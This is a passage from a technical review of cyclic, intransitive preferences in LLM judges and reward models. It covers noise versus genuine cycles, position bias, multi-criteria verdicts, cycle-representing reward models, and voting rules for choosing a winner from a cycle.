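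Random errors are therefore common enough to produce most of the observed cycles. Showing that they actually do is harder, and two studies that favour this explanation largely assume it.

Liu and colleagues developed a training method, topological consensus rewards, that treats cycles as a sign of random error. They assume one true ranking and the same error rate for every pair. Under these assumptions, a wrong verdict between two candidates far apart in the ranking tends to belong to many cycles, because each candidate ranked between them completes a cycle whenever the judge compares it correctly with both. Correct verdicts belong to fewer cycles because those cycles need an error elsewhere.

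Liu and colleagues tested the idea in simulations. Their method computes a ranking from the verdicts and identifies the verdicts that contradict it. Of these, 85.2% were errors, compared with 20.1% of all verdicts. This is good evidence that cycles help locate errors when errors cause the cycles. But the simulated judges had no cycles in their underlying preferences, so the result doesn't show what causes cycles in an actual judge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that responses with different strengths can produce genuine cycles, and that their method may then discard valid preferences.

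Gupta and Kumar describe the cycles in their summary comparisons as "sparse noise" because repairing the rankings did not help. They computed the ranking that contradicts the fewest verdicts and measured its correlation with human ratings of coherence. Compared with ranking by win rate, the correlation rose from 0.571 to 0.643 for Llama, fell from 0.714 to 0.643 for GPT-4o-mini, and stayed the same for the other two judges. But when few triples are cyclic, a repair changes little whether or not the cycles are noise.

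The paper also describes the concentration of cycles in a few documents as "not random noise". This concentration doesn't settle whether the cycles are noise or real preferences either, because Bradley–Terry noise would also concentrate cycles in documents whose summaries are close in quality.

In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) treat cycles as noise when building leaderboards. They reword each prompt in several ways that preserve its meaning, have a judge compare the models' responses to every version, and drop the versions with too many cycles before fitting a ranking. This removes bad data if the cycles come from unreliable verdicts, but if some are real, it also removes prompts on which the judge has no ranking, and the leaderboard will look more consistent than the judge is.

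### Evidence for several orderings in one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (September 2026) provides the most direct test of the noise account. In the study, seven open-weight language models chose repeatedly between items on four lists of 50. They decided which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which US city had more inhabitants, and which isotope had the longer half-life. None of these tasks involves comparing responses to a prompt, though judging jokes comes closest.

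The study's null model covers the family of models in which every item has one score and independent noise is added to both scores before each choice. This family includes Bradley–Terry, and all its members satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least as reliably as A beats B and B beats C. The researchers measured the average shortfall from this requirement over all triples. To see how much shortfall noise alone could produce, they estimated each item's strength from its average win probability, fitted a curve that predicts win probability from the difference in strength, and simulated 1,000 datasets from it. The curve could have any shape as long as it never decreased.

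The real shortfalls exceeded the simulated ones for nearly every model and task. Prompt wording and presentation order did not explain the excess. The researchers labeled the options with random letters and repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of four prompt versions and two orders. With these controls, the main text reports p < 0.01 for all models and tasks, while an appendix gives p ≤ 0.05 for every test and 0.001, the lowest possible value, for most. The typical excess varied widely, from 0.01 to 0.06 or so on jokes, and was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas.

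These results are evidence against a single ranking with uniform noise, but they don't measure cycles. A judge can violate strong stochastic transitivity and still have a ranking, as with A, B and D in the four-candidate example. Some pairs may be harder to compare than their difference in quality suggests. The study does include one clear cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

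The researchers propose that each model contains several orderings and draws on one of them for each choice. In their model, i beats j with probability

Σ_k π_k [α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ(θ_ik − θ_jk)].

Here π_k is the probability of using ordering k, θ_ik is the score of item i in that ordering, and α_k is the probability of a coin flip instead of a Bradley–Terry choice. To test the model, they hid all comparisons for a fifth of the item pairs, fitted the model to the rest, and predicted the hidden results, repeating this for each fifth. In most cases it predicted them as well as or better than a single ordering did. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for cities and jokes. The evidence for several orderings is therefore weak for jokes, the task most like judging responses.

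Multiple orderings cannot explain all the violations either. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the fit put nearly all the weight on one ordering, yet the excess shortfall remained. For half-lives, the excess shortfall was 0.041 for Gemma 3 12B, which had one ordering, and 0.019 for GPT-OSS 20B, which had two. The researchers note that errors correlated across comparisons could look like multiple orderings, and that they have not confirmed the orderings by other means, such as examining the models' written reasoning.

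The factual tasks show that a model's preferences can be stable and still wrong. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the nineteenth-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and forty-first in its main one. Triples with Denver violated strong stochastic transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with 5.7% for all triples. Repeating the question would reproduce these inconsistent judgments, even though the cities have a true ranking by size.

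### Several criteria merged into one verdict

A deterministic judge can have cyclic preferences if it considers several criteria. For example, if it scores responses A, B and C on accuracy, clarity and completeness, and prefers the response in each pair that is better on at least two of these, it can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 7 | 6 |
| Clarity | 4 | 9 | 8 |
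| Completeness | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| Total | 19 | 21 | 23 |

Response A beats B on accuracy and completeness, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and completeness. This is Condorcet's paradox with criteria in place of voters. The cycle arises because each comparison is decided by the number of criteria a response wins, regardless of the margins. B beats C by one point on two criteria but loses by four on the third. Adding up the scores would rank C first, B second and A third, and any fixed weighting of the criteria would also give a ranking, possibly with ties.

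Two criteria are enough if the judge switches between them. The psychologist Amos Tversky studied such choices in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). Some of his participants chose between gambles by the size of the prize when the chances of winning were similar, and by the chances when they differed more. A judge could treat accuracy and readability in the same way, choosing the more accurate response if the scores differ by at least two points and the more readable one otherwise:

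| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Readability | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Candidate A beats B and B beats C on readability, because each pair is nearly equal in accuracy. The accuracy gap between A and C is larger, so C beats A on accuracy. Each decision is reasonable, but together they form a cycle.

Judging prompts sometimes contain similar rules. One prompt used by Liu and colleagues tells the judge to pick the more accurate response if only one has significant factual errors, and otherwise to weigh five criteria. If the judge decides what counts as "significant" by comparing the two responses, it is following Tversky's pattern. But the judge produced cycles on 6.7% of benchmark prompts with these instructions and 6.3% with much shorter ones, which only tell it to look for differences in safety, helpfulness, accuracy or clarity. The detailed rules apparently made little difference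 here, although a judge can weigh several criteria without being told how.

Zhang and colleagues found that cycles are less common when a judge considers one checklist item at a time, which is more direct evidence for merged criteria. Either the cycles that remained within single items have another cause, or the items themselves combine several considerations. "Coherence", for example, could cover both the order of the sentences and the links between them.

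### Criteria that change with the pair

The judge may also apply different criteria to different pairs. If two answers to a medical question disagree on a dose, the judge may compare them mainly on accuracy, but if they give the same dose, it may compare them on tone. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, call this "situational preference" and offer it as an explanation for inconsistent judgments.

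One experiment tested language models as judges on 650 questions with six answers each, comparing every pair in both orders. It measured inconsistency for each set of answers as the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a ranking, with ties allowed. This measure fell by 11.0% when judges first wrote their own criteria for the question. The result fits the explanation that judges change their standard between pairs, since written criteria should keep it the same, but it is weak evidence about cycles. The measure includes verdicts from both orders, so each pair whose verdict depends on the order adds at least one to the count. Disagreement between the two orders fell by 16.1% in the same test, which could account for much or all of the improvement.

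*Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) suggests a similar cause for cycles in document search. Queries that require reasoning often lead to intransitive judgments because a document can be relevant in several valid ways. One document might answer the question directly, while another explains the method for answering it.

### A judge that imitates a divided population

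Language models learn from text by many authors, and developers often train them further on the choices of many annotators. A judge might therefore reproduce the views of a divided population. *Multiple latent orderings* gives this as its reason for proposing several orderings and calls the model a "parliament of thoughts".

Suppose a judge imitates the three groups of voters in Condorcet's example and picks a group at random for each comparison. A then beats B, B beats C, and C beats A with probability 2/3 each. If the judge compares each pair once, its verdicts form this cycle 30% of the time and the reverse cycle 4% of the time. Every group has a consistent ranking, but more queries make the cycle clearer, as they would for a judge with a real cycle. The judge would avoid cycles only if it used the same group for all three comparisons.

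If the judge draws from a fixed mixture of rankings, the probabilities of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A can add up to at most 2, because any single ranking agrees with at most two of those three verdicts. Condorcet's example reaches this limit. In the four-candidate example, the probabilities add up to 0.90 + 0.58 + 0.65 = 2.13, so no mixture of rankings could produce that matrix. Either the judge's standard depends on which two responses it is comparing, or the presentation affected the verdicts.

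### Position bias

Position bias is an error, but repeating a comparison in the same order does not remove it. Suppose three responses are equally good and the judge chooses the first one shown 70% of the time. If a program always shows A before B, B before C, and C before A, the majority verdicts will form a cycle, and more queries will make the cycle more certain. If it always shows A before both others, and B before C, the same bias produces a false ranking with A at the top.

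Biases toward an answer's position are common. When Feng and colleagues swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs, a small Qwen3 model on 44.4%, and Llama3-8B-Instruct on 76.2%. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be chance.

Judging every pair equally often in both orders removes cycles caused by a simple position bias. Let d be the better response's lead in Bradley–Terry score and b the bonus for being shown first. The better response wins with probability σ(d + b) when shown first and σ(d − b) when shown second. The average of the two is above ½ whenever d is positive, even if b differs from pair to pair. A strong bias pushes the average towards ½, so a developer needs more queries to see which response is better. If order changes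 which criterion the judge applies, averaging may not remove the cycles.

### How to separate the accounts

To tell noise from real preferences, we need to check whether the same three responses form the same cycle when the judge compares them again. The overall rate of cycles is not enough, because a judge that flipped coins would also have a steady rate, with cycles in about a quarter of triples. Feng and colleagues ran two judges ten times each and found that their average inconsistency scores barely changed, which they took as a sign that the scores reflect the models' reasoning and not random variation. But averages over 650 questions would also be stable if different triples formed cycles in every run.

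Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, distinguish consistency within a run from agreement between runs, which is necessary for telling noise from real preferences. A judge with a fixed cycle is inconsistent within each run but gives the same verdicts every time, while a noisy judge's verdicts change between runs. In their experiments, LLMs judged which people should get housing or emergency care first, not which responses were better. The share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the number of people grew, whereas a Bradley–Terry model with evenly spaced scores predicts a steep fall. However, they sampled the smaller groups at random from the larger ones. This makes the expected share of cyclic triples the same for every group size, whatever causes the cycles, so the result isn't evidence against noise.

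A better experiment would sample several candidates per prompt from one policy and compare every pair a few times in both orders. It would then query the triples that look cyclic many more times and discard the original verdicts. Reusing those verdicts would bias the test towards finding real cycles, because the researchers chose the triples for forming cycles in them. Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of 50 about 95% of the time on average, but close pairs need far more verdicts. Reliably distinguishing a probability of 0.58 from ½ takes about 300 queries.

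If the majority verdicts settle into a ranking, the original cycles were noise. If they settle into a cycle, researchers can look for the cause by changing one part of the procedure at a time.

| Cause | Result of many queries | Change that should remove the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | A ranking | None needed beyond more queries |
| Position bias | A cycle that depends on the order shown | Equal numbers of queries in both orders |
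| Criteria merged by majority | A stable cycle | Fixed weights, or one criterion at a time |
| Criteria that change with the pair | A stable cycle, possibly with probabilities adding up to more than 2 | One written standard for all pairs |
| A mixture of rankings | A stable cycle, with probabilities adding up to at most 2 | One specified point of view |

Repeating comparisons cannot separate noise from real preferences in a trained pairwise reward model, because the model normally outputs the same probability each time it sees the same text, so every cycle recurs. Researchers could instead train several copies on different samples of the preference data and compare the same candidates with each copy. Cycles that appear in only one copy would suggest errors from limited data, while cycles shared by most copies would suggest that the cause is the preferences in the data or a bias built into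 the model's design.

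## How can a reward model forbid, reduce or represent cycles?

A developer can forbid cycles by giving each response a single score. They can reduce cycles by averaging a pairwise judge's probabilities or cleaning its training data. They can also represent cycles by giving each response a vector instead of a single score. Forbidding cycles discards information only if some of them reflect real preferences rather than noise.

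### Scores from a judge's probability distribution

A scalar reward model forbids cycles by design, and so does a prompted language model that rates each response separately. When a prompt asks for a score from 1 to 9, the model assigns a probability to each score. Developers usually keep only the most probable score, the mode, but they could instead take the mean, weighting each score by its probability. For example, a judge might give one response a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, and another response a 7 with probability 0.9 and a 6 with probability 0.1. Both responses have a mode of 7, but their means are 7.4 and 6.9.

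*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the mode and the mean of the judgment distribution for four judges on RewardBench and MT-Bench, which pair a preferred response with a worse one. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 cases across separate and pairwise judging. Much of its advantage comes from breaking ties. On RewardBench, the mode produced ties on 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama-3.1-8B, and the mean was right in about 70% of these ties.

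The mode and the mean both rule out cycles because they reduce each response to one number. Other ways of comparing two score distributions do not. Suppose a judge spreads its probability evenly over three scores for each response:

| Response | Possible scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

If we draw one score for each response, A's score is higher than B's with probability 5/9, and the same is true of B's over C's and C's over A's. A rule that prefers the response more likely to score higher therefore produces a cycle, although the three mean scores are equal.

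In practice such cycles are rare. Wang and colleagues measured intransitivity on triples of MT-Bench responses, with and without written reasoning before the judgment. They counted a violation when A beat B and B beat or tied with C, but A did not beat C.

| Method | GPT-4o, reasoning | GPT-4o, no reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | Llama-3.1-8B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, more likely to be higher | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
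| Pairwise, combining the verdicts from both orders | 2.6% | 2.2% | 23.4% | 21.8% |
| Pairwise, averaging the probabilities from both orders | 0.7% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 2.3% |

The weaker judge was far less transitive in pairwise comparisons, and averaging its probabilities removed most of the violations. Many of those violations were probably inconsistent ties rather than cycles, because combining two verdicts gives a tie whenever the order of the responses changes the winner. Averaged probabilities are rarely exactly equal, so the last row is closer to a rate of strict cycles. Written reasoning raised the violation rate for both judges and both pairwise methods, as Xu and colleagues found with GPT-4-Turbo.

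Scoring each response separately, which forbids cycles, made the strong judge less accurate and the weak one more accurate. On MT-Bench without written reasoning, GPT-4o chose the preferred response 83.2% of the time with mean scores and 85.9% with averaged pairwise probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B did so 81.5% of the time with scores and 76.5% with pairwise probabilities. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend pairwise ranking for large judges and separate scores for small ones. For GPT-4o, the extra accuracy seems worth transitivity violations in 0.3% of triples.

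### Cleaning the training data

Developers often train a small judge on the verdicts of a larger one, so the small judge may learn the larger one's inconsistencies. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, remove inconsistent verdicts before this training. Their method has four steps:

1. The larger judge, Qwen2.5-Max, compares 14 responses to each question, with every pair in both orders. If both orders give the same winner, the graph gets one arrow. If they disagree, it gets arrows in both directions, which stand for a tie.
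2. An algorithm finds the graph's strongly connected components, the largest groups in which a path of arrows leads from every response to every other. In a ranking without ties, each response is its own component, while the members of a cycle always share one.
3. Inside each larger component, the method erases the arrows and counts each response's wins, with a tie counting as a win for both. The response with more wins then beats the one with fewer, and equal counts give a tie.
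4. The method keeps only the original verdicts that agree with the new graph.

In the four-candidate example, A, B and C share a component and D has its own. A, B and C have two wins each, so the new graph ties them. If the larger judge had to name a winner every time, none of its verdicts matches a tie, so the filter discards every comparison among the three and keeps only those with D. Because the filter ignores probabilities, it discards the judge's strong preference for A over B (0.90) along with the weak one for B over C (0.58). Counting wins is an aggregation rule called the Copeland score, and the filter applies it before training starts.

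Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a judge on either all the verdicts or the filtered set, about 80% of the total. They trained separate judges for each of five sets of questions and tested them on responses from seven other models. They also compared the judges with human annotators on about 650 questions.

| Judge | Responses in a non-transitive component | Agreement with humans |
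|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Max, the source of the verdicts | 68.0% | 68.9% |
| Small judge, all verdicts | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Small judge, filtered verdicts | 50.5% | 67.1% |

Using less data does not explain the drop from 64.3% to 50.5%, because removing a random 20% of the verdicts instead left the rates close to those for the full data. The rate for a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fell similarly, from about 61% to 48%.

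These percentages are the share of responses that are in a component with at least two others, excluding components that consist entirely of ties. They are therefore not comparable with the 1% to 6% of cyclic triples in most other studies. Suppose a judge ranks seven responses consistently, except that the lowest beats the highest. All seven then belong to one component, so the rate is 100%, even though only 5 of the 35 triples are cyclic. A tie can also join responses into a component, as when A beats B, B beats C, and A ties with C.

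Some of the improvement may therefore come from fewer ties rather than fewer cycles. Whenever the two orders disagree about a pair, the filter drops at least one verdict, so the small judge gets fewer examples of order-dependent judging. The filter helped less when the prompt allowed ties. The rate fell by 4 to 6 points on four question sets and rose by almost 3 points on the fifth.

The gain in human agreement is also small, at 0.6 points, or about four questions out of 650. Greater transitivity does not guarantee greater accuracy, since Qwen2.5-Max agreed with the annotators more often than either small judge even though its verdicts were the least transitive of the three. If some of Qwen2.5-Max's cycles reflect real preferences, the filter trains the small judge on a ranking that does not match them.

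### A vector for each response

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, by Zhang and colleagues, proposes the General Preference Model, which can represent cycles while processing each response only once. The model turns the prompt and one response into a vector, called a preference embedding, and compares two responses by combining their vectors.

In the simplest version, each vector has two coordinates, so response i becomes a point (a_i, b_i). The model scales the vector to length 1, which puts every response on a circle. It then rotates the vector of i by 90 degrees and takes the inner product with the vector of j. The result, multiplied by a positive number λ that depends on the prompt, is the log-odds that i beats j:

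s(i, j) = λ(a_i b_j − b_i a_j), and P(i beats j) = σ(s(i, j)).

Swapping i and j reverses the sign of s, a property called skew-symmetry. The probability that i beats j and the probability that j beats i therefore always add up to 1. The model has no position bias because it doesn't process the responses in any order. Training works as it does for a Bradley–Terry model.

On the circle, the expression in brackets equals sin(θ_j − θ_i), where θ is the angle of each response. Response i beats j if j is less than half a turn anticlockwise from i. We can represent rock-paper-scissors by placing A at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each loser is 120° anticlockwise from the winner. The sine of 120° is 0.87, so each of these wins has probability 0.70 when λ = 1 and 0.93 when λ = 3.

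The same formula can represent an ordinary ranking. If the vectors can vary in length, (r_i, 1) and (r_j, 1) give s = r_i − r_j when λ = 1, which is the score difference used in the Bradley–Terry model. Larger versions add the results from several pairs of coordinates, each with its own λ. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different pairs may capture different aspects of a response, such as correctness and style.

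The model also needs much less compute than a judge that must process every pair. For 16 candidates, it replaces the judge's 120 or 240 runs with 16 runs and 120 short calculations on the vectors. But the model never processes two responses together, so each vector has to contain any information about its response that would matter where the two disagree.

### What the expressiveness theorem guarantees

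Zhang and colleagues prove that their model can represent any pattern of preferences among n candidates. Let P be the table of log-odds, where P_ij is the log-odds that i beats j and P_ji = −P_ij. For any such P, there are n vectors, each with 2n coordinates, whose pairwise products reproduce P.

The proof constructs a vector for each candidate i. The first half has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and the second half is column i of P divided by two. When the formula combines the vectors of i and j, the 1 in each vector picks out one entry from the other, giving P_ij/2 and P_ji/2. Subtracting the second from the first gives P_ij.

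Each vector in this proof stores the candidate's own results against all the others, so the construction requires the results in advance and needs longer vectors as the number of candidates grows. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained used vectors with only two to eight coordinates and had to compute each one from the text of a single response. The theorem shows that the formula can represent any cycle if the vectors are long enough, but it doesn't guarantee that a model of a given size can learn one.

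The experiment on constructed cycles shows that small models can learn at least simple ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a General Preference Model and a Bradley–Terry model on four cyclic datasets they had built from UltraFeedback ratings. The General Preference Model predicted 100% of the preferences in each dataset, and the Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry results to random guessing, but a scalar model can match two of the three preferences in any cycle. If the test weighted all three equally, the highest possible score for the Bradley–Terry model was 66.7%, and three of its four results came close to that. The test used different comparison pairs from the training set but the same datasets, so a score of 100% is not evidence that the model would recognise cycles on new prompts.

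### When one candidate beats a whole cycle

Huang and colleagues, in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, point out a weakness of the General Preference Model. With two coordinates, the model cannot represent a cycle among A, B and C together with a fourth response that beats all three. A response on the circle beats only those less than half a turn ahead of it, so A, B and C would all have to lie within the half circle ahead of the fourth response. Responses within half a circle form a ranking, because each beats those ahead of it, so A, B and C could not form a cycle.

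The same argument rules out a response that loses to every member of the cycle, so a two-coordinate model also cannot represent the four-candidate example, in which D loses to A, B and C. A model with four or more coordinates can represent some cycles together with a dominant response. But Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed number of coordinates, there is a cycle that the model cannot represent together with a dominant response.

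Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model adds a separate score to the vector:

s(i, j) = r_i − r_j + v_iᵀ W v_j.

The difference r_i − r_j is the usual Bradley–Terry term. In the cyclic term, v_i and v_j are the responses' vectors, and W is a skew-symmetric matrix that plays the same role as the rotation above. Because the vectors have length 1, the cyclic term is bounded, so a response with a high enough r beats every member of the cycle. The implementation also bounds r, and that bound must be large enough to let r outweigh the cyclic term. The model still processes each response only once.

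The hybrid model is a smaller change than the theorem might suggest. Huang and colleagues note that it is equivalent to a constrained General Preference Model with extra coordinates (r, c), where c is a constant. A larger General Preference Model could therefore represent the same preferences if its vectors were not restricted to length 1. The hybrid reserves the extra coordinates for a ranking, which may make the ranking easier to learn.

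An experiment with constructed data supports this. Each set of responses contained a cycle plus one dominant response. Accuracy first rose from about 50% to 75% as the models learned which response was dominant but still performed at chance within the cycle, then rose towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The hybrid completed the first stage faster than a General Preference Model with four coordinates and reached a higher final accuracy. A version of the General Preference Model with two coordinates failed to learn the cycle.

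### What the "cyclic" term contains

The hybrid's design follows a theorem from game theory that any skew-symmetric score function can be split into two parts in exactly one way. The first part is a difference f(i) − f(j), where f(i) is the average log-odds of response i against the whole population of responses. The second part is the remainder, which averages zero for every response. Huang and colleagues call these the transitive and cyclic components.

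But the cyclic component can be large even when the preferences contain no cycle. In the four-candidate example, A, B and D form a ranking. If these three make up the whole population, f is 0.80 for A, 0.25 for B and −1.05 for D. The table splits the log-odds, with rounded values.

| Comparison | Log-odds | Transitive component | Cyclic component |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2.20 | 0.55 | 1.65 |
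| B over D | 2.94 | 1.30 | 1.65 |
| A over D | 0.20 | 1.85 | −1.65 |

A's win over D is much narrower than its other results predict, and the cyclic component accounts for the difference. For A, B and C, which do form a cycle, the same calculation gives a cyclic component of only 1.05. The component measures how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model, which they can do without forming a cycle. In a trained model, the cyclic term could mainly correct the strength of ordinary preferences.

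The trained cyclic term may not be purely cyclic in the theorem's sense. It averages zero for every response if the average vector is zero, but in one model based on Gemma-2B-it, the average vector was about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the term may therefore also represent part of the ranking.

### Do benchmark gains come from cycles?

Both models have outscored Bradley–Terry models on ordinary benchmarks. On RewardBench, Zhang and colleagues raised average accuracy from 74.85% to 82.29% with Gemma-2B-it and from 90.56% to 91.90% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on about 80,000 preference pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2.

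| Model | Coordinates | Gemma-2B-it | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 1 | 55.93% | 70.10% |
| General Preference Model | 2 | 55.32% | 70.08% |
| General Preference Model | 4 | 56.40% | 69.69% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 2 + 1 | 57.63% | 70.95% |
| Hybrid Reward-Cyclic | 4 + 1 | 57.12% | 70.67% |

The best hybrid beat the best other model by 1.23 points with Gemma and 0.85 points with Llama. The General Preference Model had almost none of its large RewardBench advantage here, and with Llama it did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry.

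Neither benchmark can show that these gains come from representing cycles, because the correct answers contain no cycles. RewardBench consists of separate pairs, which cannot form a cycle. RewardBench 2 compares several responses to the same prompt, but it only tests whether good responses rank above bad ones. A scalar model could in principle get every question right on both. If a model with a cyclic term does better, the extra coordinates, the prompt-dependent weights or the limits on the scores must have helped it learn a better ranking.

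The differences are also small compared with the effects of other design choices. Huang and colleagues removed the prompt-dependent weights, the limit on r and the fixed vector length one at a time. With 2 + 1 coordinates, each removal lowered the average by 0.34 to 1.14 points. With 4 + 1 coordinates, three of the six removals raised it, and one Llama variant reached 71.25%, higher than any full model.

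They also cite the benchmark's Ties category, in which several answers are correct, as evidence that the hybrid handles complex preferences. With Llama, the hybrid scored 74.51% there and Bradley–Terry scored 73.53%. All scores in this category are multiples of 1/102, so the difference appears to be a single prompt.

A more direct test would check whether the model predicts all three verdicts on new prompts where people, or a reference judge, repeatedly form the same cycle. A scalar model of any size can get at most two of the three right, so extra capacity for ranking could not explain getting all three right.

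A model that passed this test would still need a rule for choosing a winner, and some rules would cancel out the cyclic preferences it had learned. For example, if the cyclic term averages zero over the candidates, ranking them by average log-odds gives the same order as ranking them by r alone.

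## Which rules pick a winner from a cycle, and how do they differ?

In the four-candidate example, Copeland scores leave A, B and C tied, Borda scores favour A, and both maximin and the Kemeny order favour C. The maximal lottery chooses C most often but sometimes chooses A or B. All of these rules use the results of every pair, whereas knockout brackets and sequential comparisons use only some, so their winner can depend on the order in which the candidates meet.

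### Copeland, Borda and maximin

Three simple rules score each candidate from its own row of the preference matrix. A candidate's Copeland score is the number of other candidates it beats, its Borda score is the sum of its win probabilities, and its maximin score is its lowest win probability. Each rule picks the candidate with the highest score. Contet and colleagues call such rules "myopic" because a candidate's score ignores the comparisons between other candidates.

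| | A | B | C | D | Copeland | Borda | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 2 | 1.80 | 0.35 |
| **B** | 0.10 | – | 0.58 | 0.95 | 2 | 1.63 | 0.10 |
| **C** | 0.65 | 0.42 | – | 0.70 | 2 | 1.77 | 0.42 |
| **D** | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.30 | – | 0 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

A rule that uses only the tournament graph cannot break the Copeland tie, because A, B and C each beat D, beat one of the other two members of the cycle and lose to the other. A developer who counts wins therefore needs a tie-breaker. Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, proposes choosing the candidate with the smallest loss among those with the most wins. Here that is C, because B beats C at only 0.58, while C beats A at 0.65 and A beats B at 0.90. Holliday notes that many voting rules reduce to "smallest loss" when there are three candidates but diverge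 once there are four.

Borda puts A first because A beats B by a large margin. A's lead over C is only 0.03, and C would win if the probability of A beating B were 0.86 instead of 0.90. If the probabilities came from 100 independent queries per pair, the standard error of the difference between A and C would be about 0.13, too large to determine which has the higher Borda score.

With a single verdict per pair, every entry in the matrix is 0 or 1. The Borda score then equals the Copeland score, the number of wins. Maximin gives every member of the cycle a score of 0, because each one loses at least once. Borda and maximin can break the tie only if the developer has probabilities or repeated verdicts.

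### The Kemeny order

The Kemeny order is the ranking that contradicts the pairwise verdicts as little as possible. We can measure a contradiction by the margin, the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. In the cycle, A beats B by 0.80, B beats C by 0.16, and C beats A by 0.30.

D loses to everyone, so it belongs in last place. Any ranking of the other three must contradict at least one arrow of the cycle, and three rankings contradict exactly one:

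- A, B, C, D contradicts C's win over A, at a cost of 0.30.
- B, C, A, D contradicts A's win over B, at a cost of 0.80.
- C, A, B, D contradicts B's win over C, at a cost of 0.16.

The Kemeny order is therefore C, A, B, D. If we counted contradicted arrows instead of adding their margins, the three rankings would tie.

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, show that finding this order is the same as solving the minimum feedback arc set problem on a graph, which is to find the set of arrows with the smallest total weight whose removal leaves no cycle. For a single cycle of three, that means removing the weakest arrow. When several cycles overlap, removing one strong arrow they share can remove less total weight than removing a weak arrow from each.

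### The maximal lottery

A maximal lottery picks the winner at random, with probabilities set so that no candidate beats the random choice more than half the time. Such a lottery always exists. It is an optimal strategy in a game where two players each name a candidate and the judge decides the winner, and von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that every game of this kind has one.

Let p_A, p_B and p_C be the probabilities of choosing A, B and C. In a cycle of three, the lottery has to break even against each member, which means that its average margin is zero:

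- against A: −0.80 p_B + 0.30 p_C = 0
- against B: 0.80 p_A − 0.16 p_C = 0
- against C: −0.30 p_A + 0.16 p_B = 0

The solution is p_A : p_B : p_C = 0.16 : 0.30 : 0.80. Dividing by the total of 1.26 gives 0.127 for A, 0.238 for B and 0.635 for C. This lottery beats D 74% of the time, so D gets a probability of zero.

Each candidate's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so, oddly, a candidate's share can fall when it wins by more. If A's win over B became certain, A's share would fall from 0.127 to 0.110 and C's would rise to 0.685. C gains because B, the only candidate that beats C, gets a smaller share when it loses to A more heavily. Under Borda, the same change would raise A's score to 1.90 and leave C's unchanged.

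### Why a Bradley–Terry fit ranks by Borda score

Developers often fit a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts and rank candidates by the fitted scores. If every pair has the same number of verdicts, this gives the same order as Borda.

Let p_ij be the probability that i beats j in the preference matrix. The fit chooses scores r that minimise the loss

L = −Σ_{i<j} [p_ij log σ(r_i − r_j) + p_ji log σ(r_j − r_i)].

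The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z). Differentiating L with respect to r_i and using p_ji = 1 − p_ij gives

∂L/∂r_i = Σ_{j≠i} [σ(r_i − r_j) − p_ij].

At the minimum this is zero, so

Σ_{j≠i} σ(r_i − r_j) = Σ_{j≠i} p_ij.

The left side is the Borda score that the fitted model predicts for candidate i, and the right side is i's actual Borda score. If r_i > r_k, the model gives i a better chance than k against every third candidate, and more than an even chance against k. So i has a higher predicted Borda score than k, and therefore a higher actual one. By the same argument, equal fitted scores mean equal Borda scores, so ranking candidates by fitted score gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score.

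*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this for reward models trained on comparisons from people with different preferences, with a small penalty on large scores to guarantee a unique solution. Sports statisticians have long known a version of this result. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* calls it "familiar" that the model ranks teams in the order of their won-lost records when every team plays every other equally often.

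In the example, with D's score set to 0, the fitted scores are 1.08 for A, 1.05 for C and 0.90 for B. This order matches the Borda ranking, but the fitted probabilities are poor. The model gives A a 0.54 chance of beating B, compared with 0.90 in the matrix.

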